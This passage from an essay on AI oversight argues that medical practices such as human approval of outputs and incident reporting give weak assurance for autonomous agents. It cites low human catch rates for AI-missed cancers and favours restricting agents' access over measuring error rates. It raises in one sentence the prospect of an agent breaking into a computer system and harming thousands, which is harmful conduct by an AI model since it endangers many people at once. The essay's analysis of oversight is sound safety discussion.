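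But much of the medical evidence should make people less confident in these practices. British readers caught only 39% of the cancers their AI had missed, and the FDA's incident database contains almost no missed diagnoses. A company that copies the procedures without the evidence on how often they fail could be falsely reassured by a rule that a human must approve every output, or by an absence of complaints.

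The objection is stronger for agents that can act on their own. The sample sizes used in medicine are adequate only if the sampled cases resemble the rest and each error does limited harm. A missed cancer harms one patient, but an agent that breaks into a computer system could harm thousands of people in a single run. Even a perfectly measured average error rate is a poor guide to that risk. The medical practices can give a fair estimate of the risk from a model that only reviews contracts, but for an agent with access to important systems, restricting what it can reach matters more than measuring how often it goes wrong.
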